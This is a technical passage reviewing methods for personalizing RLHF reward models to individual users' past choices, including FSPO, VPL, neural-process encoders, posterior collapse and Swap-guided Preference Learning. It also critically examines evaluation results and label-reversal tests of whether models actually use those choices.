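Text also takes up far more room. GPO uses one input position for each past answer, however long the answer is. Singh and colleagues' responses average about 250 words, so eight comparisons come to roughly 4,000 words before counting the prompts. Current language models can fit this much text, but the amount of computation is a bigger problem. With full attention, it grows with the square of the input's length, and in RLHF a reward model has to score every response the chatbot produces in training.

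Wang and colleagues timed the scoring of 32 examples with two small language models. Storing the user's history in fast weights, as their method does, was 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as keeping it in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model for each user took at least three times as long as the in-context method. Developers can speed up the in-context method by processing the history once and storing the intermediate results, but the model must still attend to them when it scores each new response. Singh and colleagues propose replacing the comparisons with a short description of the user, which the developer can store and reuse.

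### FSPO: a policy that implies a reward

Singh and colleagues' Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) trains a policy, which is a language model that writes responses. It doesn't train a separate reward model, but the policy implicitly defines one.

To see how, start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to find a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model π_ref. The penalty for moving away has a weight β. Write x for the whole input, here the user's past choices and the new prompt together. The best policy is then

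π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards. A response therefore has a high implied reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. This result comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on comparisons.

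Let h be the log of that probability ratio for the chosen response, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh). Singh and colleagues mostly use a related loss called IPO,

(h − 1/(2β))².

Once the model gets a comparison right, DPO's Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss starts rising when h passes a target. With β = 0.1, that target is 5, so raising h from 3 to 8 lowers the DPO loss from 0.55 to 0.37 but raises the IPO loss from 4 to 9. The choice made little difference on Singh and colleagues' largest task, where win rates were 81.3% for DPO and 82.6% for IPO.

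FSPO is a form of meta-learning because each training example contains four or eight of a user's choices, followed by a new prompt. The loss applies to a held-out pair of responses from the same user. If a simulated user preferred taking the kids to a museum over a bar crawl, training makes the model more likely to suggest family activities in Mexico and less likely to suggest Cancún's nightlife. Training starts from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, and first raises the probability of the preferred responses, then applies the IPO loss.

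Singh and colleagues point out that N choices carry at most N bits of information. The answers to one fixed set of eight comparisons can therefore distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. Anything more specific has to come from what the model has learned about which tastes go together.

### Describing the user first

Singh and colleagues add an optional step, which they call user description rationalization. The model first writes a description of the user from the past choices, then responds using the prompt, the choices and the description. To train this step, they sample descriptions from the model and treat the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred. Only simulated users come with a true description, so this training isn't possible with ordinary preference data.

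The step raised FSPO's win rate from 82.6% to 90.3% on the largest task. GPO got worse when Zhao and colleagues added descriptions, but FSPO is built on a pretrained language model, which has the general knowledge to use them.

The descriptions are only partly accurate. In one example, the user is a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a popular travel blog, loves spontaneous adventures and cares about financial security. The model describes someone thoughtful and nature-loving who values human connection over material wealth, and suggests volunteering in a community garden. It captures her concern for well-being but misses the blog and the love of adventure.

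### Making simulated users diverse and consistent

Singh and colleagues couldn't find a suitable large dataset of real people's choices, so they used language models to generate more than a million comparisons across three kinds of task. In Reviews, users differ in whether they want positive or negative, short or long reviews of films and books. In ELIX ("Explain Like I'm X"), they differ in education. Roleplay, the largest, has 1,500 simulated users who ask general questions, such as what to do at the weekend. Each of these users starts as a short description based on age, gender and location.

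Without variety in the training data, some real users will have tastes that the model never had to infer during training. When a language model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers have an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Singh and colleagues therefore asked the model first for several viewpoints on each question, then for a response from each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos and another a cooking class. This lowered the average similarity to 0.78, and using several language models lowered it to 0.71.

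The choices must also be consistent, because the model can't learn from a user whose choices follow no pattern. Singh and colleagues had a language model label each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and discarded pairs on which the label changed. They found that incomplete user descriptions also caused inconsistency. If a description doesn't mention food, the labelling model may choose vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't settle a comparison, they had the model pick a response at random and add a sentence to the description that would justify the choice. They then relabelled all of the user's comparisons with the completed description.

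The additions made repeated labels for the same comparison much more consistent, reducing their average entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. That is roughly the difference between choosing the same response two times in three and choosing it 97 times in 100.

Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks also keep the simulated users from being mere stereotypes. That seems right, but if someone was made vegan at random, their choices about holidays or podcasts contain no clue to it, and a model needs such cross-topic clues to generalize from eight choices. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because they held that meta-learning needs some overlap between users. Disagreement between real people has no such limit, and few of them are as consistent as a simulated user whose description determines every choice.

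### Win rates with simulated users

To test FSPO, Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simulated user's true description and had it choose between two responses to the same prompt, one from the method being tested and one from the original Llama model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o chose the method's response. The Roleplay results below are for users and questions that were not in training.

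| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Training to imitate preferred responses, with the user's past choices as context | 62.8% |
| Original model prompted with the user's past choices | 63.2% |
| IPO without the user's past choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model prompted with the true description | 90.9% |

In the first row, a model trained with the user's past choices in its context, but only to imitate preferred responses, did no better than prompting. FSPO trains that model further to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and gains about 20 points.

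The IPO model (third row) has no information about the user, yet it beats the original model 72.4% of the time, presumably because it has learned what most simulated users like. Much of FSPO's lead over the original model therefore doesn't come from personalization. With only four past choices, FSPO's win rate was 72.1%, no better than IPO's.

The last row is also a weaker benchmark than the upper bound Singh and colleagues call it, because the model in that row had no training on the simulated users' choices. An FSPO model given the true description might do better. Their conclusion that writing a description almost closes the gap relies on treating that row as the upper bound.

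Prompting alone worked much better on ELIX. On the easy version, which has five levels of education, it reached 92.4%, compared with 97.8% for FSPO. On the harder version, it reached 81.4%, compared with 91.8% for FSPO. A language model can probably recognize a preference for childlike explanations without special training. Prompting did less well on Reviews with users who combined two traits, such as wanting reviews that are both short and negative. FSPO's training data contained no such users. Going from four examples to eight lowered the prompted model's win rate from 61.9% to 59.1% but raised FSPO's from 71.3% to 73.6%.

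FSPO trains a policy, so these figures are win rates, not reward-model accuracies. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to an opponent's, so it depends partly on how well the policy writes and how weak the opponent is. A policy could win 80% of the time and still be poor at predicting which of two other responses a user would choose.

Singh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the implied reward once, on PRISM, and report 82.8%, compared with 61.7% for IPO. They don't describe how they divided the data. PRISM has up to four answers per prompt, so the context could have included the same answers the model was judging, unless they kept all the pairs from a prompt together.

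### The test with real people

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. For each of nine questions, participants chose between two responses, and these choices became the support set. For 11 more questions, they chose between FSPO's response and one from another model. The researchers asked them to pick the response they preferred and found most helpful. To make the comparison fair, the researchers prompted the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs and made sure that both responses covered the same number of viewpoints.

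Participants preferred FSPO to the original Llama model 68.2% of the time, and to a model fine-tuned on responses from the same dataset 72.3% of the time. The first version of the paper, Singh, Hsu and colleagues' *FSPO* (2025), reported 71.2% against the original model with 25 participants. If those 25 are among the 50 in the later version, the other 25 preferred FSPO to the original model about 65% of the time.

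The preference for FSPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and colleagues report a p-value below one in a hundred million. However, their binomial test treats every answer as independent, even though each person gave 11.

The study can't establish that people preferred FSPO because it had adapted to them. Neither opponent had learned from the responses that the simulated users rejected. The IPO model had, and with simulated users it won 72.4% of comparisons with the same Llama model without any information about the user. The study didn't show real participants the IPO model's responses, or responses adapted to somebody else's choices. Without either control, it is quite possible that most of the 68% comes from FSPO giving better responses in general.

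The questions were also like those in the simulated data, mostly requests for recommendations. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary, but it goes further than most work in the field, which tests personalization only on fixed pairs of responses.

### Learning over repeated interaction

FSPO's participants made all their choices before the model responded to them. In Lau, Choi and colleagues' *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (2024), the support set grows during use. The user asks a question, the model generates two responses, the user picks one, and the comparison becomes part of the context for the next question. Training uses the DPO loss, with the earlier comparisons as part of the policy's input.

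Ideally, training would also teach the model to generate pairs whose comparison reveals the most about the user. That is difficult because the history would then depend on the model being trained. Lau and colleagues avoid the problem by training on histories of responses from a fixed reference policy, so the model learns to use a history but gets no reward for producing an informative one. This could become a weakness in use because, as the model grows more confident about a user, its two responses are likely to become more alike, and the choice between them will reveal less.

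They tested the idea on a toy problem without language. Each question is a list of three numbers with four possible responses, and three groups of users each rank those responses differently. Over 15 turns, the model's rewards rose for all three groups and for a user with a mixture of their preferences. It outperformed a method that trains one model per group and searches 100 blends of those models for the best fit.

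The result shows that a transformer with fixed weights can keep improving as its history grows. But the model only had to infer which of three known rankings, or what mixture of them, applied to the user. In conversation, it would have to use a user's taste in one subject to predict their taste in another. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on large language models.

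### What the model does with the context

In-context adaptation has strong practical advantages: it requires no training per user, a new choice can take effect immediately, and removing an old choice leaves no trace of it in the model. It can also draw on what a language model has learned about people, which two weights or a small transformer can't.

The weakness of this method is that the model may make little use of the choices. A small enough gradient step on a user's comparisons always improves the model's fit to them, because the loss specifies which response the user chose. In a prompt, that information is a few words among thousands, and the model has to learn what they imply. It may never learn this if it can lower its training loss in an easier way. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the context and found that in-context reward models usually made the same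 predictions.

FSPO's data offer one such easier way. Some Roleplay questions are about topics specific to a trait, such as retirement for an elderly person or breast cancer screening for a woman. A support set that includes these questions reveals the user's age or sex regardless of which responses the user chose. In the study with real people, Singh and colleagues likewise used participants' age group, gender and continent to select the questions. Some of the adaptation may therefore come from the questions alone. Running FSPO with the nine questions and their responses in the context, but without the participants' choices, would show how much.

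## Encoding a user's past choices into a vector

An encoder processes a user's past choices once and turns them into a vector, the latent code, which the reward model uses to score responses. An in-context model has to attend to those choices every time it scores a response. Adapting to a new user takes no gradient steps, and the developer stores only the user's latent code, which has 512 or 1,024 numbers in most of the language-model experiments below.

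Statisticians call this approach amortized inference. Inference here means working out from a user's choices what that user is probably like, which would normally take a separate calculation or fit for each person. Amortized inference instead trains one network to approximate the answer for any user. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and the network then needs little computation for each user. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses amortized inference for a purpose other than telling users apart, inferring a single reward function from several kinds of feedback, including comparisons, ratings and demonstrations.

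### The exact calculation for a small population

The invented example is small enough that we can calculate exactly what an encoder approximates. Suppose 80% of users are type A, with weights (1, 0), and care only about thoroughness. The other 20% are type B, with weights (−1, 1), and dislike thoroughness but like warmth. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that each type would make the newcomer's choices.

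| Choice | Probability for type A | Probability for type B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 82% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 38% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 62% | 1.0 |

Multiplying the ratios shows that a type B user is about 6.6 times as likely as a type A user to make all three choices. But type A users are four times as common, so the odds that the newcomer is type B are 6.6 to 4, a probability of about 0.62. The third choice did not affect this result because both types are equally likely to make it.

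The newcomer's fourth choice was a response one unit less thorough and 0.3 units warmer than the alternative. A type A user would choose it 27% of the time and a type B user 79% of the time. Weighting these figures by the probability of each type gives a prediction of 59%, up from 37% before the newcomer had made any choices. The gradient step from (1, 0) gave a similar 57%, but that depended on the step size.

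A network can learn to make this prediction without being given the two types or Bayes' rule. Among the training users who make the same three choices, 62% are type B, and 59% make the fourth choice. The Bradley–Terry loss on the fourth choice is therefore lowest when the network predicts 59%. With real users, the network has to generalize because two users rarely judge the same responses. Its predictions also reflect the mix of users it was trained on, so they may be less accurate for a new user from outside that population.

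### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar and colleagues built the best-known encoder of this kind, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). It predicts a user's choice in four steps:

1. A language model turns each past prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response into one vector per comparison.
3. An attention layer combines these vectors and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the latent code.
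4. The model draws a code z from this Gaussian distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new response. Another small network turns the result into the reward r(x, y, z).

The probability of a choice is the usual Bradley–Terry formula with the code as an additional input:

P(A chosen over B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

The encoder outputs a distribution so that it can represent uncertainty about the user. Ideally, the distribution is wider when the user's choices fit more kinds of people. Poddar and colleagues also use this uncertainty to select the questions that would reveal the most about a user.

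During training, they repeated each labelled comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's past choices. They found this essential for learning an effective encoder on the larger data sets. Singh and colleagues similarly draw a new subset of a user's choices each time that user comes up.

### The evidence lower bound

Training should make users' actual choices probable under the model. Since nobody observes the true code, this means averaging over every possible code:

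log P(choices) = log ∫ P(choices | z) p(z) dz.

The prior p(z) describes what users are like before they have made any choices, and is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Computing the integral is impractical when z has hundreds of coordinates. VPL instead maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the log probability, called the evidence lower bound:

E[ log P(choices | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | S) ‖ p(z) ).

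Here q(z | S) is the encoder's distribution over codes z given the support set S, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The expression is a lower bound when the weight β is 1.

The left-hand term measures fit. It is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, so it is high when the sampled codes make the user's choices probable. The other term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a Gaussian code it is

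½ Σ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² ),

summed over the coordinates. It is zero if the encoder outputs the prior, and it grows as the mean moves away from 0 or the distribution narrows.

The two-type population shows how the terms balance. In this population, the code can simply be the user's type, and the encoder outputs the probability that a new user is type B.

| Probability given to type B | Fit | Penalty | Fit minus penalty |
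|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the prior) | −2.38 | 0 | −2.38 |
| 62% (the exact answer) | −1.59 | 0.42 | −2.01 |
| 100% | −0.88 | 1.61 | −2.49 |

Being certain of type B fits the three choices best, but the penalty for that certainty outweighs the improvement in fit. The total is highest at the exact answer from Bayes' rule, where it equals the true log probability of the choices.

Drawing a random code would normally block the gradient from reaching the encoder. VPL avoids this with the reparameterization trick, which computes z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise that doesn't depend on the encoder. Training can then adjust μ and σ like any other network outputs.

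In practice β was often far below 1. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for one of their language data sets and to 0 for UF-P. A small β makes sense because each code in their language experiments predicts just one new comparison. On average, a code can't improve the log probability of that comparison by more than the information it carries about the user, and the average penalty is at least that large. At β = 1, then, the model could do no better than ignore the user's choices.

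But at β = 0 the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log probability, and it doesn't train the encoder to represent its uncertainty. Randomness in the code usually makes the reward less accurate, so training tends to narrow the distribution even when the encoder has seen only a few ambiguous choices. The UF-P results are evidence that an encoder can distinguish simulated users, but not that the variational penalty helps.

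### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues found that different codes produced rewards on very different scales. Comparisons do little to prevent this. If a simulated user never contradicts themselves, larger reward differences always fit their choices better, and training may inflate them more for some codes than for others. This doesn't reduce accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the differences. But users with the largest rewards dominate the training of a single policy for all users. Rewards on different scales also make it hard to find cases where users disagree.

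To fix this, they replace each reward with an average probability. For a given code, they compute the probability that the user would prefer an option to each of many others sampled from the data, then take the mean. The result lies between 0 and 1. It amounts to a Borda count for a single user, so it avoids mixing majority and minority tastes. However, it still reflects how often an option wins more than how strongly the user likes it.

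Experiments in a simulated maze compared several ways of rescaling rewards. Using average probabilities produced the most successful policies, while dividing by the average reward produced very poor ones. The experiments did not include training a chatbot on the language reward models, so they don't show whether rescaling works for chatbots.

### The original experiments

The first tests used simulated robots. In the maze, users wanted the robot to go to different places, and it had to infer each user's destination from a few comparisons. A policy trained on a shared reward model headed for the wrong goal, while VPL's policy did about as well as one given the true goal. In another task, a robot had to put a bowl in one of five places. VPL clearly outperformed the shared model even with 100 users who ranked the places differently.

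For their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues built a data set called Pets from sentences about four animals. Its two types of simulated user agree that birds are best and rabbits worst, but disagree about dogs and cats. The researchers trained reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Pets and on UF-P.

| Data set | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
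| UF-P-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In a single run with the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4% accuracy on UF-P-2. An ordinary reward model trained only on the UF-P-4 user who values honesty predicted 77.0% of that user's choices correctly. That figure is only a rough ceiling, because other users may be harder to predict, but it suggests that VPL learned most of what could be learned on UF-P-2 and much less on UF-P-4.

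VPL still outperformed the shared model when errors were introduced by flipping a quarter of the past choices. When half were flipped, the choices carried no information and the two methods performed equally well.

The past choices came from a fixed pool of comparisons, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues liken this to a known set of survey questions and list it as a limitation. With so few questions, an encoder could memorize what each answer implies about the user's type without learning to recognize helpfulness or honesty in unfamiliar text.

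### Neural-process encoders

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, drop the prior and the penalty altogether. Their encoder is a neural process, a type of network that learns to turn a set of observations directly into predictions. It computes

z = h₂( mean of h₁(chosen, rejected) ),

where the network h₁ turns each comparison into a vector, the mean runs over all the user's past comparisons, and the network h₂ turns the mean into the code. The result doesn't depend on the order of the comparisons, and the same encoder can handle any number of them. The code is a single vector, with no distribution around it.

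In each training round, Kobalczyk and colleagues draw a user, encode up to ten of that user's comparisons, and compute the Bradley–Terry loss on 20 others. This is a simple form of meta-training in which the encoder performs the adaptation. Some rounds provide no past comparisons, so the model also learns what to predict for someone who has made no choices, whereas VPL relies on its prior for this. Unlike VPL, the model has no explicit measure of uncertainty. A neural process can also output a distribution, but they chose a single vector for simplicity.

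VPL with β = 0 is close to this method because both train an encoder only on how well its code predicts other choices, though VPL still adds noise to the code. Kobalczyk and colleagues call their approach a generalization of VPL because it accepts any number of comparisons, but VPL's training on UF-P-4 also varied the number, from two to eight.

The encoder's first test was a toy problem in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Two equally large groups of users agree about numbers up to 0.5, but above that one group prefers higher numbers and the other prefers lower ones. With no past choices, the model got 75.2% of comparisons right, the same as a single model shared by all users. Accuracy rose to 88.2% with three choices and 97.2% with ten. A further test used two simulated users, one defined by UltraFeedback's helpfulness ratings and the other by its honesty ratings, as in UF-P-2.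 After ten choices, the model was nearly as accurate as separate reward models trained for each user.

### Only disagreements identify a user

Some comparisons, like the newcomer's third, reveal nothing about a user's type. Kobalczyk and colleagues worked out how much this matters in a simple case. Each response has a helpfulness score and an honesty score, with correlation ρ between them. Half the users always choose the more helpful response, and the other half always choose the more honest one. A single choice reveals the user's type if the two scores favour different responses; otherwise we can only guess.

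For normally distributed scores, the two types disagree on a fraction ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. A guess is wrong half the time, so after one choice the lowest possible error rate is

¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This gives an error of 0% when the scores are perfectly opposed, 25% when they are unrelated, and 50% when they always agree. At ρ = 0.7, the types disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and the error is 37%. Trained encoders came close to these limits, but those trained on more strongly correlated scores did worse.

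The same thing happened with real text, where an encoder trained on data in which the helpfulness and honesty users disagreed on only half the pairs was significantly less accurate than encoders trained on data with 75% or 100% disagreement. Agreement between users therefore makes a new user's choices less informative and gives the encoder fewer examples from which to learn to tell users apart.

UF-P-2 avoids both problems because it excludes every pair on which the two users agree. Encoding a user's choices is harder with ordinary preference data, where most people reject a wrong or incoherent answer.

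### Posterior collapse

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL often failed to learn anything about users. Its codes for different types of user formed a single cluster, and it was no more accurate than a shared reward model. This failure is called posterior collapse, in which the latent code carries no information about the user and the reward model does not use it. It was already known in other models with latent codes, but Kim and Kim believe they were the first to report it in preference learning.

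They suggest two causes. The encoder has to compress noisy, complicated text into one vector, so its codes are unreliable while it is still learning. And the reward model already receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without the code.

These causes can reinforce each other. If the code is mostly noise early in training, the reward model can lower its loss by relying on general quality and giving the code little weight. Changing the code then hardly changes the reward, so the encoder gets almost no gradient from the reward model's loss. With so little gradient opposing it, even a tiny KL penalty pulls the encoder's output towards the prior. Kim and Kim observed this drift. The means and log-variances varied at first, then settled near 0, their values under the prior.

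To test for collapse, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of a user's past choices and fed the swapped pairs to the encoder. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in a prompt to test an in-context model's predictions, whereas this test checks the encoder's output. The exact calculation in the invented example would pass easily, because reversing the newcomer's three choices lowers the probability of type B from 62% to 2%.

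On Pets, the encoder based on Llama 3.2 3B also passed. During training, its mean μ for the original choices became roughly the negative of its mean for the swapped ones, while its variance stayed the same for both. The encoder based on Llama 3.1 8B collapsed, and swapping the choices changed neither the mean nor the variance.

On UF-P, Kim and Kim counted the active dimensions of the code, those whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. VPL had none on UF-P-4 at any of the three penalty weights (β) they tried. On UF-P-2 with the smaller language model, 0% of dimensions were active at β = 3 × 10⁻⁷, 88% at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 14% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the penalty were the main cause of collapse, collapse should have been least likely at the smallest weight, so the lack of a useful training signal seems a better explanation.

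A code can have active dimensions and still fail to meaningfully improve accuracy. On UF-P-2, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a shared model. The codes differed between users, but either they didn't reflect users' preferences or the reward model didn't use them. They might have varied with the topics of the past prompts. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would reveal this.

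These results are hard to reconcile with the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported for VPL on UF-P-2. The datasets seem to differ. A shared model scored about 50% on the original UF-P-2 but 62% on Kim and Kim's version, which presumably includes many pairs on which the two users agree. Kim and Kim's version is also much larger, with 55,636 training examples, compared with about 4,000 pairs per user in the original. Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments suggest that the additional agreement could itself have weakened the encoder's training. Kim and Kim also didn't report results for β = 0, the setting that Poddar and colleagues used. When users disagree constantly, VPL may therefore be less fragile than these results imply. But real users agree about a great deal, so Kim and Kim's version is the more realistic test in this respect.

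### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds the swap test into training. For every user, the encoder also processes the choices of an imaginary user who picked the other option in each comparison. SPL adds three components to VPL.

**A guidance loss.** Write μ and ℓ for the encoder's mean and log-variance, and μ′ and ℓ′ for the same outputs after the swap. The guidance loss is

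½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η, normally 0.1, is the weight on the variance part. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. An encoder that ignores which response the user chose gives μ = μ′, which makes the part for the mean as large as possible.

VPL's Gaussian has a single peak, but a new user's choices may fit two quite different types of person. The Gaussian would then have to centre on one type, or spread out around a point between them that describes neither. SPL therefore transforms the Gaussian sample with an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of steps that shift and stretch each coordinate by amounts that depend on the coordinates before it. A few steps can produce a distribution with several peaks.

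Kim and Kim's version, the Preferential Inverse Autoregressive Flow (P-IAF), keeps two kinds of information apart. The encoder outputs an additional vector, c for the original choices and c′ for the swapped ones. P-IAF splits it into

c_d = ½ (c − c′) and c_s = ½ (c + c′).

Swapping the choices reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. Information that comes from the prompts and responses alone, regardless of which response the user chose, cancels out of c_d. P-IAF uses c_d only to shift the coordinates and c_s only to stretch them. Kim and Kim prove that this gives a tighter upper bound than an ordinary flow does on how far the predictions for a user and their opposite are from being mirror images. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular model.

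VPL attaches the code to the response's embedding. SPL instead uses adaptive conditioning, in which the code determines a scale and a shift for each coordinate of the embedding, so it can strengthen or weaken individual features of a response for a particular user. Kim and Kim intend the adjustment to be small when the code is uninformative, so that the reward model stays close to one shared by all users.

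### What prevents the collapse

SPL didn't collapse at any of the penalty weights in Kim and Kim's main comparison. Its accuracy on UF-P-4 was 61.6% with the smaller language model and 62.2% with the larger one, 4 to 5 points above a shared model. The gain on UF-P-2 was only about 1 point. SPL took less than 2% longer to train than VPL.

They also removed the components one by one, using UF-P-4 and the larger language model.

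| Components added to VPL | Accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 0% |
| Guidance loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive conditioning | 57.0% | 0% |
| Guidance loss and adaptive conditioning | 56.9% | 0% |
| P-IAF | 59.1% | 11% |
| P-IAF and adaptive conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| P-IAF and guidance loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

P-IAF is the most important component. Every version without it collapsed, and combining it with either of the other components was enough for almost full accuracy. The guidance loss mattered more with the smaller language model, where removing it lowered SPL's accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. Replacing P-IAF with an ordinary flow gave 60.6% accuracy with the larger model, so both the additional flexibility and the separation of c_d from c_s seem to contribute.

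Adaptive conditioning helped when the data were noisy. With a quarter of the preference labels flipped, the smaller model scored 61.4% with full SPL and 58.1% with SPL without adaptive conditioning. The latter version still had 80% of the code's dimensions active, another sign that an active code doesn't ensure good predictions.

The idea of mirrored users came from Pets, a data set that suits it unusually well. The past choices in Pets are all between dogs and cats, so the opposite of a dog lover is a cat lover, and the population contains both. In UF-P-4, the mirror of a user who wants the most honest answer would want the least honest one, and no such user exists. SPL still beat the shared model by more than 4 points on UF-P-4. Mirroring probably helps because it forces the encoder to capture which response the user chose, even if people don't come in opposite pairs.

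The gains also depend on having enough choices. Kim and Kim normally supplied up to eight, but with only two to four, SPL scored 58.1% on UF-P-4, 1.2 points above the shared model. Since UF-P has no unseen users, even the best results show only that the encoder can recognize four user types from its training data. In later comparisons by other researchers, encoders often barely beat a shared reward model.

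### Comparisons that stay on users' devices

Collapse becomes more likely when each encoder trains on little data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which comparisons stay on users' devices and only model updates and summary statistics go to a central server. Each device has few comparisons, often all reflecting the same taste, so the KL penalty can overwhelm what the encoder learns from them.

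One method uses a prior that pulls each code towards a weighted mixture of the codes from other devices, rather than towards the same standard Gaussian. Each device learns which of the others to weight most. An additional loss draws the codes towards a few orthogonal reference vectors, which keeps the codes for different tastes apart.

The test used ten training devices and ten new ones. Half of the 20 devices held comparisons about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the trained policy's responses against those of an untuned model. For helpfulness on the new devices, the win rate was 63.2% with this method and 49.3% with a plain federated version of VPL. But the new devices held the same two kinds of preference as the training devices, so the encoder only had to identify which kind each device held.

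## Testing whether the model uses the user's choices by reversing them

Kim and Kim detected collapsed encoders by reversing a user's past choices and checking whether the latent code changed. A similar test works for any personalized reward model if we check its predictions instead of a latent code. We keep the prompts and responses in the support set the same, swap which response the user chose in each pair, and check whether the model now predicts the opposite choice on a new pair.

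In the invented example, the model took one gradient step from the weights (1, 0) using the newcomer's first three choices. It then gave a 57% chance to the fourth choice, a response that was less thorough but warmer than its rival. If the newcomer had picked the other response in all three pairs, one step from the same starting point would have led to weights of about (1.15, −1.13) and a chance of 18%. A shared reward model gives 27% either way.

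### Choices and topics

A question about retirement, like some in FSPO's data, is a clue to the user's age whichever response the user chose. Predicting tastes from such clues isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means guessing what people with similar questions tend to like, and users can't correct the guess by choosing differently. For example, a pensioner who always picks the joking answer would still get a model that favours serious ones if other pensioners tend to prefer them.

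Reversing the choices in a user's history tests whether the model uses them, because nothing else in the history changes. Accuracy alone can't show this. If people who ask similar questions have similar tastes, a model that has learned to use only the topics will beat a shared reward model, even on unseen users. Replacing the user's history with another person's can't isolate the effect of the choices either, because it usually changes the topics too.

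### Selecting valid reversals

Wang and colleagues applied the test to in-context reward models. They first had to work out which reversals should change a prediction, because many shouldn't. In the two-type population from the previous section, both types were equally likely to make the newcomer's third choice, so reversing that choice alone gives no evidence about the newcomer's type. If everyone prefers the same response in the new pair, no change to the history should change the prediction.

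With simulated users, the researchers can look up what everyone in the population prefers. They swapped the labels in some or all of a user's past pairs and kept the altered history only if it met these conditions:

1. The original choices leave no doubt about which response in the new pair the user prefers.
2. At least one simulated user would have made the altered choices.
3. Every simulated user who would have made them prefers the other response in the new pair.

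On UF-P-2, the helpfulness user and the honesty user disagree about every pair, so turning one user's history into the other's requires reversing all the past choices. On UF-P-4, reversing one or two choices may be enough to turn a history that fits the helpfulness user into one that fits the truthfulness user. PersonalLLM has more than a hundred simulated users, but the four past choices that Wang and colleagues supply allow only 16 patterns of answers. Several users will often share a pattern, and the reversal counts only if they all agree about the new pair.

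The flip rate measures how often a valid reversal changes an initially correct prediction to the other response. If one of a new pair's four valid reversals changes the prediction, that pair contributes 25%. The flip rate is the average of these percentages over all the pairs that the model initially predicted correctly, so a pair with many valid reversals counts the same as a pair with one.

The flip rate is 0% for a model that ignores the choices and 100% for one that always follows them. A model whose predictions changed at random whenever its input changed would score about 50%, so a flip rate near 50% isn't evidence that a model has used half of the choices.

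### In-context models rarely change their predictions

Wang and colleagues tested two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, as in-context reward models on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. The average flip rate was 14.05%. An unfamiliar prompt format could explain why Zhao and colleagues found that survey examples in a prompt made predictions worse, but it can't explain this result, because Wang and colleagues' models were trained on prompts of exactly this kind.

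On UF-P-2, the Qwen model had a flip rate of 6.8% and an accuracy of 53.3% on test comparisons. Both results reflect the same failure, since a model that makes the same predictions for both users always scores 50% on this data set.

The models had not learned to ignore the history. On UF-P-2, the Qwen model's training accuracy was 48.4% without the user's past comparisons and 97.1% with them, and the Llama model's rose from 49.6% to 99.8%. The models used something in the history to fit the training data, but it helped little on new comparisons.

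Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the history contained, and never learned to connect the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with the right responses.

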